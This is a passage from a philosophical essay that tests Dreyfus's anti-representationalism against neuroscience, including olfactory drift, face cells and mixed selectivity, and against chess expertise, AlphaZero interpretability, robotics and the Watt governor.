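5. The researchers plotted the height of this shared wave at each electrode, as on a contour map of hills and valleys.

The wave changed shape with every sniff, so its shape could not be used to identify the odour. But the map was the same each time the rabbit smelled a given odour, even though turbulence in the nose makes each sniff excite a different set of receptors.

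The map also depended on what the rabbit had learned. It changed strikingly when the researchers altered the reward that went with the odour. Freeman also reports that teaching animals new odours changed the maps for those they already knew. In one test, a rabbit learned to recognize the smell of sawdust and then banana, and when it smelled sawdust again, the map differed from the earlier one.

The recordings show that information about an odour is spread across the bulb. Freeman concludes further that every neuron in the bulb takes part in every perception of an odour. The recordings can't establish this, because an average over thousands of cells would look much the same if some of them were silent or highly specialized. Freeman's explanation for the maps is more speculative. He infers that cells active together during training form an assembly, so that exciting any part of it excites the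 whole. He also argues that the bulb is chaotic, meaning that a tiny input can switch it from one overall pattern to another, but some of his main evidence for this comes from a computer model.

Freeman at first treated these results as compatible with computation. Skarda and Freeman (1987), in *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, suggested that the bulb might use computational mechanisms like those in connectionist models, which are neural networks. These networks have distributed representations, in which a pattern over many units represents something and each unit takes part in many patterns. Learning something new can alter all the patterns, because they share connections. Freeman's maps, each a list of about sixty numbers, could be representations of this kind.

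### What Dreyfus built on Freeman

Dreyfus drew a more radical conclusion. He relied on Freeman's idea of an attractor, a state towards which the bulb's activity tends, as a ball anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom. Each odour that has come to matter to the rabbit has its own attractor. When the rabbit sniffs a carrot, the input determines which attractor the activity moves towards and then has no further effect. That attractor already reflects the rabbit's past experience with carrots and directly prepares it to eat this one or carry it off, so the rabbit doesn't form a description of the carrot and infer that carrots are edible.

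In Dreyfus's view, the attractor therefore corresponds to the carrot's significance for the rabbit, not to the carrot or its smell. Because each new significance reshapes all the bowls, he agreed with Freeman that the brain contains no fixed representations. He also thought Freeman's account might explain how a rabbit, or a person, responds to a change of context. According to Freeman, the whole set of bowls collapses and forms again with every sniff, so the animal never gets stuck in one.

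Dreyfus admitted that much was missing from Freeman's model. Freeman did not claim to know in detail how changes in connections create an attractor. Dreyfus thought the model also needed a separate learning process to control how the rabbit approaches and eats the carrot. He wrote that "time will tell" whether Freeman was on the right track.

Even if Freeman was right, his model keeps more of the traditional view than Dreyfus suggests. Freeman describes each pattern as discrete, since it begins and ends abruptly, and Dreyfus cites this as the reason a digital computer can model the bulb. A bowl that collects many different inputs and leads to one kind of behaviour also sorts those inputs into a category. If the rabbit uses the resulting pattern to deal with carrots, the pattern is a representation in the ordinary sense, even if it represents "something to eat" rather than carrots. Dreyfus's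 better point is that the pattern isn't context-free, because what the rabbit learns about bananas affects its pattern for sawdust. But the rabbit still recognizes sawdust, so either something about the pattern stays the same or the parts of the brain that use it change too.

### Odour patterns that drift

The sawdust map may have changed because time had passed, not because the rabbit had learned about banana. Freeman found that maps stayed the same as long as the training did, which counts against this explanation. But later research found that odour patterns in the piriform cortex, which receives signals from the bulb, change even without training.

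Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, followed 379 neurons in six mice over 32 days. Every eight days, the mice smelled four or eight neutral odours, seven times each. Only 2.8% of the neurons responded stably throughout. Within a day, the strength of a neuron's response to an odour on some trials accounted for 94% of the variation in response strength on others. That figure fell to 52% after eight days and 8% after 32.

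The researchers also trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, to identify odours from the first fifth of a second of the response. Trained on the first day's recordings, it was right 74% of the time on that day and 33% on the last, when guessing would have given 25%. A classifier trained and tested on the last day's recordings would have done nearly as well as the original did on the first day. Schoonover and colleagues wrote in Nature in 2021 that the activity could distinguish the odours at any moment, although the responses drifted.

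This is strong evidence against fixed representations in the piriform cortex, but it doesn't support the idea that the patterns follow significance. In another experiment, five mice received a foot shock with one odour. They kept retreating from that odour for the rest of the experiment, so its significance lasted. But its pattern changed by about 1.2 degrees a day, compared with 1.0 for neutral odours. A change of 90 degrees would mean that the old and new patterns were unrelated. Familiarity had a larger effect. Odours that the mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4 degrees a day and unfamiliar ones by 0.9, but this difference disappeared once the daily exposure stopped.

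Schoonover and colleagues suggest that the piriform cortex may be a scratch pad, which learns quickly and overwrites what it has learned. Mice could then identify odours using a more stable area, possibly one that gets its information directly from the olfactory bulb. Studies disagree about how stable the bulb itself is. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2023) reports fairly stable responses over months, in single neurons and across the population. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds*, found drift there too. A classifier for pairs of very similar odours was right 71% of the time on the day of its training, but only 56% of the time on recordings from six days earlier or later. Guessing would give 50%.

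Zheng and colleagues also had mice smell eight mixtures of the same two chemicals in different proportions. The patterns drifted over nine days but largely kept their order, from the mixture with the least of one chemical to the mixture with the most. The drift was somewhat like turning a street map on a table. Someone who memorized where a street lay on the table will now point to the wrong place, but the streets are still in the same order. A feature of this kind lies in the relations among patterns, not in any single pattern.

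Such relations may not always last. Schoonover and colleagues tested for them in the piriform cortex with very dissimilar odours and found that they drifted too. *Representational maps in the brain* (2024), however, describes experiments in which piriform activity reflected the chemical similarities among a large set of odours. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* (2026) offers a network model in which the main structure of the activity stays stable in the olfactory bulb but drifts in the piriform cortex. The piriform cortex may be a special case, because its connections have no obvious spatial order. But Washington University in St. Louis has reported research by Ji Xia and colleagues in which neurons in primary visual cortex also changed their responses to the same stimulus over time, though vision was expected to be steadier.

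### Neurons that respond to mixtures

In the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and following rules, many neurons respond to combinations of features. Suppose a monkey sees squares and circles, each either red or green. A neuron with pure selectivity might fire for red, whatever the shape. One with linear mixed selectivity might raise its firing rate by one fixed amount for red and another for square. One with nonlinear mixed selectivity might fire only for red squares.

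*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains why nonlinear mixed selectivity is useful. Each of the four stimuli can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the neurons' firing rates. If all the neurons have pure or linear mixed selectivity, the four points lie on a plane. A straight cut can make 14 of the 16 possible divisions, including red from green and square from round, but it can't separate red squares and green circles from green squares and red circles (exclusive-or). A neuron that fires only for red squares lifts one point out of the plane, and a flat cut can then make all 16 divisions.

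This neuron does the same job as the conjunction in the staircase example. But the brain doesn't need a dedicated neuron for every conjunction, because a population of neurons that mix features in irregular ways also spreads the points out. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported such mixing in recordings from 237 prefrontal neurons. Monkeys had to remember which two of four pictures they had seen, and in which order. The 12 possible sequences and two versions of the task made 24 conditions. The activity had close to the maximum number of dimensions when the monkeys answered correctly and fewer when they made mistakes, which suggests that the mixing helped them. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) add in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* that purely random connections explain only part of the mixing, so learning may shape it.

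It is less clear how common such mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found only limited nonlinear mixing in the two areas it compared. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found neurons with mixed responses in monkeys, but also neurons that responded only to a number or only to a decision.

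Too much mixing would make it hard to generalize. If every neuron responded to just one combination of features, what a monkey learned about red squares would not carry over to red circles. In 2020, Silvia Bernardi and colleagues tested whether the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus avoid this problem. Monkeys learned how to respond to four pictures and which of them led to a reward. Occasionally the rules switched without warning to a second set, so there were eight conditions. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which set of rules was in force from the neural activity for some of the pictures, then tested it on the activity for the others. It performed better than chance, so the change of rules must have shifted the activity in a similar direction whichever picture the monkey saw. The activity also had enough dimensions to support many other classifications.

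Such a direction is a population-level feature. It keeps roughly the same meaning as other things vary, even though the neurons that contribute to it respond to mixtures. Similarly, in the number experiment, the neural signal for the decision "same" or "different" carried over to new pairs of numbers. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information* (2025) describes another advantage of mixing, that one population can carry several variables with little interference between them.

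These results are less of a problem for Dreyfus than they may seem. In each experiment, the researchers picked a few variables and trained monkeys on tasks that depended on them. This setup resembles a microworld, where Dreyfus expected explanation by features to succeed. The experiments refute the claim that brains cannot separate features at all, but they don't show that the same directions would keep their meaning outside the experiments.

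### The face code

Recognizing faces is closer to everyday life, and many psychologists consider it a model case of perceiving a whole. Yet in 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao explained the responses of face cells in monkeys with weighted sums. They generated 2,000 faces from 50 features, half of which described shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and half the appearance of the skin and other surfaces. They then recorded from 205 cells. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) gives the formula for each cell as

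r = c·f + c0

where r is the cell's response, f is the list of the face's features, c is a list of weights and c0 is a constant. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, which is the direction of change in faces that affects it most.

A cell like this can't identify a face by itself. For example, a cell with weights 4 and 2 for two features and a constant of 10 would respond to a face with feature values (2, 1) at 8 + 2 + 10 = 20. It would respond to a quite different face, with values (1, 3), at 4 + 6 + 10 = 20. A second cell with weights 1 and −1 and the same constant would distinguish the two faces, with responses of 11 and 8. Chang and Tsao used the responses of about 200 cells to work out all 50 features, and reconstructed faces that closely resembled the originals.

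If this is right, the features of a face contribute independently, much as a balcony and a lift did to the score for a flat. Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues support this with a different method in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022). They swapped eyes, mouths and heads between pictures of monkeys, and found that most cells responded to particular parts and were little affected by how the parts were combined. Rossion and Taubert reject the claim that Chang and Tsao "cracked the code" of face recognition. Chang and Tsao did use a narrow set of faces, and a formula that fits computer-generated faces might not fit everything the cells do.

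Later work found limits of this kind. The 2024 paper reports that in two of the areas it studied, the preferred axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces differ in the later part of the response. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) compared faces with other objects and found that cells' axes for the two were unrelated, whereas a cell with one fixed axis should have the same axis for both. At first, cells responded to faces along the same axis as to objects, an axis suited to detecting faces. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, they switched to a different axis.

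The same firing rate in a face cell can reflect one property early on and another a moment later, so the rate has no context-free meaning. But within each period the response still follows a weighted sum of features. The cells also switch together, so other parts of the brain could in principle use the timing to interpret them. As with McCarthy's formal contexts, one can keep the features if one also states the context, but this would again be difficult if there were always further contexts to state.

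### Does the brain use the code?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from decoding, in which researchers present known stimuli, record the activity and look for a formula that recovers one from the other. In *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019), the theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette objected that an experimenter may be able to read a code that the brain does not use. Similarly, an engineer might be able to tell which film a television is showing from fluctuations in its power consumption, but no part of the television uses those fluctuations to produce the picture.

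Brette also argued that a neuron's activity corresponds to a property only under conditions that the experimenter controls. Cell A in the earlier example reveals the tilt of a line if the brightness never changes. The experimenter knows whether it has changed, but the rest of the brain has access only to the activity of other neurons. Adding cell B solves the problem for brightness, but Brette can repeat the objection for any other property that varies. The switch in the face code is a good example of why that matters.

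Defenders of neural codes can point out that the formulas are mostly weighted sums, which neurons are well suited to compute. Freeman himself explains that a neuron in effect adds up its excitatory inputs, subtracts the inhibitory ones and fires if the total passes a threshold. If a linear classifier can read a feature from a population of neurons, a neuron with the right connections could too. This makes it plausible that the brain uses the feature, but doesn't show that it does. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* (2021) notes that researchers may not yet have discovered how other areas separate the mixed signals of the prefrontal cortex.

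A better reply is to change the brain activity and see whether behaviour changes as the code predicts. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome electrically stimulated monkey brain cells that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and the monkeys more often judged that a cloud of dots was moving that way. In 2020, Edmund Chong and colleagues used light to activate spots on the olfactory bulbs of mice. They trained the mice to recognize a particular sequence of spots as if it were an odour, then altered the sequence. Each spot contributed separately to whether the mice recognized the pattern. Earlier spots contributed more, and the contributions added up. The artificial odours were far simpler than real ones, but this is direct evidence that mice can use separate elements of activity in the olfactory bulb, where Freeman found only whole patterns.

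Drift shows that Brette's warning was also justified. After a month, the classifier for the piriform cortex performed close to chance, but the mice still retreated from the odour that had been paired with a shock, so they weren't using that classifier. Schoonover and colleagues cite Brette when they allow that the piriform cortex may represent odours together with other, unknown variables. *Wider Than the Sky* (2025) goes further and uses drift in an argument against the idea that the brain maps the world.

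The brain does not have a separate neuron for each feature. Some neurons are highly selective, but most of those in these experiments respond to several things, and their responses can change with the task and over moments or months. There is still good evidence that populations of neurons carry features, and the strongest comes from experiments that intervene in the brain. These features are usually graded rather than discrete, and researchers have shown them to be independent and context-free only over limited ranges of stimuli and time. Dreyfus was therefore right that the brain does not store a fixed token for each thing, but wrong to infer from Freeman's rabbits that it has no representations. His argument now depends on whether features that hold within one context also hold across the open-ended contexts of ordinary life, which no experiment with eight odours or 24 conditions can settle.

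## Does skilled action depend on features?

Hubert Dreyfus thought that features matter most to beginners. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that people start learning a skill by applying rules to context-free features, and that those who become experts end up responding to whole situations. If so, a theory built from features describes people who can't yet do the thing well. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, later summarized the five stages:

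1. Novice. An instructor picks out features that a beginner can recognize without having the skill, and gives rules for them. A learner driver shifts to second gear when the speedometer points to 10. A chess player learns a value for each piece and makes any exchange that gains points.
2. Advanced beginner. The learner begins to recognize "situational" aspects from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine or a weakened king's side.
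3. Competent. There is now too much to notice, so the learner chooses a plan, which determines what to attend to. A player who decides to attack the king ignores weaknesses elsewhere.
4. Proficient. The learner sees immediately what matters but still has to work out what to do. A driver feels that the car is going too fast into a wet curve, then decides whether to brake.
5. Expert. The driver's foot simply lifts off the accelerator.

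On this account, experts have replaced the novice's rules with a very large number of distinctions between situations, perhaps 100,000 types of position in chess, rather than learning to follow the rules faster. But a table in the 2004 article lists context-free elements among the things that even an expert perceives. So on this model experts can notice features, but they don't normally use them to work out what to do. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, add a sixth stage, mastery, for highly motivated performers.

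The psychologists Gobet and Chassy object in *Expertise and Intuition* that the evidence for the Dreyfuses' separate stages is poor. The same person can be an expert in one part of a field and hesitant in another. Physics experts also represent problems more abstractly than novices do, whereas the Dreyfuses describe a movement from abstract rules to concrete cases. The best support for the stages comes from Patricia Benner's interviews with nurses and observations of their work, but these methods are better suited to describing how expertise feels than to finding out what produces it.

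### Chess while adding numbers

The Dreyfus brothers tested their account on Julio Kaplan, an international master. Kaplan played a series of games against a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move, while adding numbers that he heard at about one per second. He "more than held his own". The brothers concluded that an expert can play fluently without time to see problems or construct plans.

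Gobet and Chassy note that the brothers' report omits how much weaker the opponent was, how Kaplan played without the numbers, and whether the arrangement also disturbed the opponent. In larger, controlled experiments, Trevor Robbins and colleagues (1995) found that players chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied the part of working memory that controls attention. Robbins's team used tactical positions, which require exact calculation, so Kaplan might have done better by relying on general judgment. Gobet and Chassy doubt this, because tactics are crucial at some point in nearly every game between masters.

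Other results support the brothers. In one study, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. In another, players' results at about five seconds a move accounted for 81% of the variation in their ordinary ratings. The second result is limited evidence, because players could keep the same ranking even if hurrying made all of them worse. Further studies found that grandmasters play worse with less time, though still well.

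Gobet later wrote that the Dreyfuses deny that experts search through possible moves. In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) call this a caricature. They note that *Mind over Machine* has a section on deliberation, and that its claim about experts not solving problems applies only "when things are proceeding normally". A master who senses an opportunity may calculate a sequence of moves, then judge the resulting position intuitively. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much calculation contributes. Stuart Dreyfus thought calculation wasn't crucial, since strong masters play at expert level with ten seconds a move. In *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, Gobet argues that chess expertise depends on both intuition and deliberate search.

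Even a perfect version of the Kaplan experiment could show only that Kaplan didn't need to attend to features, and he could still have used them without attending to them. Adding numbers occupies attention, so it interferes with processes that need attention but may not affect automatic ones. A fluent reader, for example, rarely notices individual letters, yet swapping a few of them slows reading down. To find out whether an expert uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and observe the effect, or compare the expert's successes and errors with those of a model that uses it.

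### Remembering chess positions

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a strong club player and a beginner, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. The master correctly placed about 16 of the 25 or so pieces, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master lost this advantage. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see familiar groups of a few pieces, or chunks, and have learned which moves go with them. On their account, a master "just sees" the right move because a chunk brings it to mind.

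Dreyfus could accept the results and reject the conclusion. A random position has no meaning as a whole, so someone who recognizes wholes should also lose the advantage there. But Gobet and Simon found in 1996 that stronger players remember random positions slightly better, and later work repeated the finding. The theory of chunks can explain this, since even a random position will contain a few familiar groups by chance, and someone who knows more groups will find more of them. The finding is harder to explain if experts store each position as "an unanalyzable whole", as the Dreyfuses put it. The effect is small, though, and it concerns memory rather than choosing moves.

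Gobet and Simon built these ideas into a program called CHREST, which learns from positions in masters' games. When it looks at a board, it works as follows:

1. A simulated eye takes in the pieces within two squares of the point where it is looking.
2. The program sorts these pieces through a series of tests to find the largest group it knows.
3. It puts a pointer to that group in a short-term memory with room for three groups.
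4. The group suggests where to look next. If it often occurs with a white pawn on a certain square, the eye moves to that square.

Some frequently recurring groups of pieces become templates, with a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. Filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, while learning a new group takes about eight seconds, which helps explain how masters remember so much from a brief look. Templates are similar to Minsky's frames, but CHREST avoids the regress of frames because it starts from the pieces and doesn't have to identify the type of situation first. Its eye movements also resemble those of masters. It looks at each point for an average of 272 milliseconds, compared with 260 for people.

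The Dreyfuses objected that a chess position contains several chunks, which may suggest different moves, and that Simon hadn't explained how a player chooses among them. A related program, CHUMP, chooses by counting how many chunks suggest each move and how often the move accompanied those chunks in training. CHUMP plays weakly because it can't look ahead, but it does better in positions that require general judgment, where players usually credit intuition, than in tactical ones. A weak program can't establish how masters think, but CHUMP does show that features can produce some of the behaviour that the Dreyfuses took as evidence against features.

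### Chess concepts in neural networks

Neural networks play much better than CHUMP without any list of chunks. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network takes in a whole position, estimates who will win, and assigns a probability to each possible move. A separate search procedure then explores the consequences, but the network's own response involves no explicit search, so it is closer to the expert's immediate impression.

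*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AlphaZero's response to a chess position draws on concepts that people use. Each layer of the network represents a position as 16,384 numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for weighted sums of these numbers that predicted concepts such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written formulas for them. After ten layers of the trained network, a weighted sum explained more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position.

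One of these concepts is king safety. Stuart Dreyfus had given a weakened king's side as an example of something that players learn to recognize although it has no precise, situation-free definition. Stockfish has a formula for king safety, and its value helps to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who will win. The formula may not capture everything a master means by a weak king's side, but it is a usable approximation. In one respect AlphaZero's training resembled the Dreyfuses' stages. Early on, its estimates depended mainly on which pieces each side had, as a novice's do. King safety became important only later, so AlphaZero's later learning consisted partly in using more features.

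Several concepts about pawns were hard or impossible to recover, and some concepts, including threats, were easier to recover from early layers than from late ones. McGrath and colleagues also warn that a network may contain information about a concept without using it.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) therefore changed AlphaZero's activations directly. For each strategic theme they studied, they found a corresponding direction in the activations and pushed the activations slightly that way. This led the network to solve more puzzles on the theme. The improvement was largest for the directions that had best identified the theme in new positions, which suggests that the network uses them to choose moves.

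Schut and colleagues also looked for concepts that human players lack, and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters by showing them AlphaZero's choices in example positions. Going by the percentages, the grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before this training and 24 of 52 different puzzles afterwards. The study had no group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, they learned them from examples rather than rules, as the Dreyfuses say experts do, yet the network represented each concept as a single direction.

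Studies of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, complicate the contrast between intuition and calculation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes an experiment in which Erik Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activations for one square with those from a slightly different position. The replacement had an unusually large effect when a piece would reach that square later in the winning sequence. Leela's network therefore looks ahead within a single immediate response. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although how it does so varies greatly with the position.

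Sandmann and colleagues then studied puzzles that Leela's network solved in its middle layers but got wrong in its final answer. Most solutions required a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers pushed its activations away from concepts such as king safety, the network recovered the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. Its choice of move, which looks like a single judgment, results from separate influences that can conflict.

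This does not establish how grandmasters choose their moves, but it undermines the inference that a player who responds to a whole position quickly and without deliberation is not using features or even looking ahead. Kaplan might have used features or looked ahead in a similar way while he added numbers. Dreyfus could still reply that chess is a microworld. The network's designers gave it the board as a list of pieces and squares, but nobody gives a driver a list of everything that could matter on a road.

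### Robots without a model of the world

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks began building robots at MIT that moved around ordinary rooms without an internal model of them. Earlier robots had typically used their sensors to build a description of the room, then planned a path through it before moving. Brooks thought that "the best model of the world is the world itself", and he gave his robots several layers of control, each of which connected sensing directly to movement. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from anything the sonar detected nearby. A second layer picked a random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third headed for distant places. The layers ran at the same time, and a higher one could influence the ones below. If someone moved a chair, the robot had no outdated map to correct.

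Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which opponents kick deadly blocks of ice at each other. Pengi used what Agre called deictic representations, which stand for whatever currently plays a certain role in the action, such as the block the player could kick now. Different blocks can play that role at different moments, and Pengi treated them all alike, whereas an ordinary symbolic program might have given each block its own name and recorded its location. Agre based the idea on Heidegger's account of hammers and other equipment. Hubert Dreyfus admitted that Agre had in one way understood Heidegger better than Dreyfus himself had, because Agre saw that the function matters and not the kind of object.

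Dreyfus nevertheless thought that Pengi has the same fault as Brooks's robots, which respond only to features that their designers fixed in advance. Pengi follows a rule to kick a block when it is close to the player. Nothing that happens to Pengi can change what counts as relevant or how it sees a block. By contrast, on Dreyfus's reading of Merleau-Ponty, when people learn their way around a city, it comes to look different to them, and they now feel drawn to turn left at a street corner. They don't store what they have learned as a description.

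This is a fair description of both systems. Brooks had left learning to future research, and Agre never claimed to be on the way to building a person. The complaint also shows that a system can give up internal models and still rely on features. Brooks's robots steer by a signal that something is close, and that signal plays the same role wherever they go. Pengi's representations depend more on context, since what they refer to changes with the situation, but the role that defines each one is fixed.

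Brooks and Dennett later joined a project to build a humanoid robot called Cog, which was supposed to speak and to coordinate its hands and eyes. Dreyfus says that it achieved none of its goals. Dennett told him that the project had made progress on all of them, but more slowly than expected because it lacked graduate students. Dreyfus blamed the assumption that human intelligence is continuous with insect intelligence, and repeated his brother's joke that the first monkey to climb a tree was not making progress towards the moon. One unsuccessful project is weak evidence for that diagnosis, especially if it was short of staff.

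### The Watt governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder gave a simpler example of control without representations, the device James Watt adapted in the eighteenth century to keep steam engines at a constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

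Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary governor that works by computation. It would measure the engine's speed, compare the result with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Each step would pass a symbol for some quantity to the next. Watt's governor has no such steps. Van Gelder described its arms with the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

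where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n depends on the gearing, g is the strength of gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The left-hand side is the acceleration of the arms. On the right, the first term is the effect of the spinning, which throws the arms outwards, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction.

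Engine speed thus affects how the arms move. The arms in turn affect the speed, because their angle sets the valve. In outline, the second equation is

dω/dt = F(ω, θ, load)

where F depends on the particular engine. Angle and speed determine each other continuously, so neither comes first.

If the arms are steady and not hanging straight down, cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long and a spindle that turns once for each turn of the engine, they settle at about 44 degrees at 50 revolutions per minute and 60 degrees at 60. Van Gelder denied that the angle represents the engine's speed. The two correspond only when the arms have settled, and if the load suddenly falls, the engine speeds up before the arms rise to match. He also thought that representation is too simple a notion for two quantities that constantly affect each other. He suggested that cognition may be more like Watt's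 governor than a computer.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arm angle does represent the speed. An engine's speed can't move a valve by itself, so engineers fitted the arms to turn speed into something that can. The angle carries information about the speed, and the valve uses this information to control the engine. The arms are sometimes wrong because they lag behind the speed, but they still represent it, just as a thermometer that takes a minute to respond still represents the temperature. Two-way influence doesn't rule out representation either, since a thermostat's reading affects the temperature it measures.

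Bechtel is right that the arm angle represents the speed in the ordinary sense of "representation", since the governor uses the angle to regulate the speed. But unlike Newell and Simon's symbols, the angle varies continuously, and no rule manipulates it as a token. Angle and speed also don't contribute independently, because the first term of the equation multiplies the square of the speed by cos θ sin θ. For a given speed, this term is zero when the arms hang straight down and largest when they are at 45 degrees. As with the staircase switches, the effect of one quantity depends on the other, although each still means the same thing. The governor is therefore an example of control without discrete or independent elements, but not of control without features.

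### Thinking about what isn't there

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that examples like Brooks's robots prove little about thinking in general, because those robots face problems that require little representation. A robot can avoid chairs by reacting directly to what it senses. They described two kinds of "representation-hungry" problem that cannot be solved this way. One is thinking about things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, as in planning next summer's holiday. The other is responding to a property that has no consistent physical appearance. Someone who picks out the valuable objects in a house may take a stamp, a violin and a share certificate, and no simple sensor responds to all three and ignores everything else.

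Expert chess involves both kinds of problem. Stuart Dreyfus accepted that masters examine sequences of moves, and explained that they can do so because a future position is as meaningful to them as the present one. But a future position isn't on the board, so a master who judges it, even intuitively, must have something in mind that stands in for it. Some masters can even play whole games blindfolded. So intuition in chess often operates on a represented position.

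Dreyfus could accept this and keep his main claim about skilled coping, which concerns responses to a situation that is present. A driver on a familiar road can let the road guide the steering. The second kind of problem is harder for him to set aside because it includes most of what he wanted to explain. A joke that goes too far, or a customer who is about to leave, may look and sound different every time. He answered that people learn to discriminate such situations directly, without representing anything. But a system that responds the same way to the stamp, the violin and the certificate must have some internal state that all three produce and other objects don't. That state would function as a feature, though it needn't be a symbol.

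### The radical views

Anthony Chemero rejected this way of thinking in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009). He proposed explaining perception and action with equations like van Gelder's, which treat an animal and its surroundings as a single system. He adopted the psychologist James Gibson's idea that animals directly perceive affordances, which are possibilities for action, such as a gap they can walk through. Chemero allowed that one could call parts of such a system representations, as Bechtel does, but thought the label adds nothing once we have the equations.

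The label does add something. Suppose the belt that drives the governor's spindle starts to slip. The spindle turns too slowly, the arms hang too low and the engine runs too fast. We can predict all this from the equation by changing the value of n. But to say that the governor has gone wrong, and that the arms now indicate too low a speed, we have to mention what the arms are for. An engineer repairing the governor needs that explanation too. Chemero is right that the equations are enough if we only want to predict the motion.

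For representation-hungry problems, radicals can point to a 2002 study by Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager. People judged, without trying, whether they could move a distant object with rods of different lengths. Their answers depended partly on the order in which they saw the rods. The researchers explained this with a dynamical model that moves between two stable states, one for each answer, and contains no description of the imagined action. This suggests that some judgments about possible actions don't require such a description, but judging whether one can use a rod is much less removed from the present situation than planning a holiday.

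In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that basic minds, which include animal minds and much of our own perception and skilled action, are directed at things without having any content. By content they mean a way of taking the world to be, which can be true or false. They point out that the number of rings in a tree corresponds to its age, but the rings don't represent the tree as being that age. In their view, the same is true of a brain state that corresponds to some feature of the world. They think content arises only when people learn a language and take part in shared practices in which claims can be right or wrong.

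Hutto and Myin can therefore agree with Clark and Toribio about much human planning, since adults who plan have language. They explain simpler kinds of imagining and remembering as re-enactments of earlier perception, which needn't have content either. The tree example is incomplete as an objection to Bechtel, because nothing in the tree uses the rings to deal with its age, while the valve does use the angle of the arms. Hutto and Myin reply that even such use makes a state only a guide to action, not a claim that could be true. This point about truth is reasonable, but it allows for internal features that guide behaviour. Schut and colleagues changed AlphaZero's moves by changing its activations, and that result doesn't depend on whether the activations can be true or false of the board.

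Animals that prepare for the future are a better test of the radical position, since they have no language. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues reported an experiment with western scrub-jays, birds that store food. The jays learned that they would get breakfast after a night in one compartment but not after a night in another. When the researchers unexpectedly gave them food to store one evening, the jays put more of it in the compartment without breakfast. Hutto and Myin could say that the birds re-enacted their hungry mornings, and others could say that they merely associated food with that compartment. On either account, something in a jay has to differ between the two compartments, persist until the evening and affect where the bird stores its food.

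## Can the parts of a thought change with context and still combine?

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Philosophers call this property of thought systematicity. A jay that can learn to store food in one of two compartments can presumably learn to store it in the other, but human thoughts are connected in this way on a much larger scale. The obvious explanation is that related thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. But people's ideas of spoons change with context, and so do many patterns in the brain, so it isn't clear that two thoughts ever share a part.

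### Coffee in a cup

In a distributed representation, each unit takes part in many patterns. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives the example of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. NETtalk represents the vowel in "we" with a 1 on its output units for "front", "tensed" and "high-frequency", and a 0 on those for "back", "stop" and "nasal". Other sounds use the same units in other combinations. NETtalk's input representation is local, with a separate unit for each letter in each of seven positions.

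It is harder to say which part of a pattern represents a concept such as coffee. In a debate in 1984, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, tries this with a deliberately crude set of features, which include these:

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
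|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
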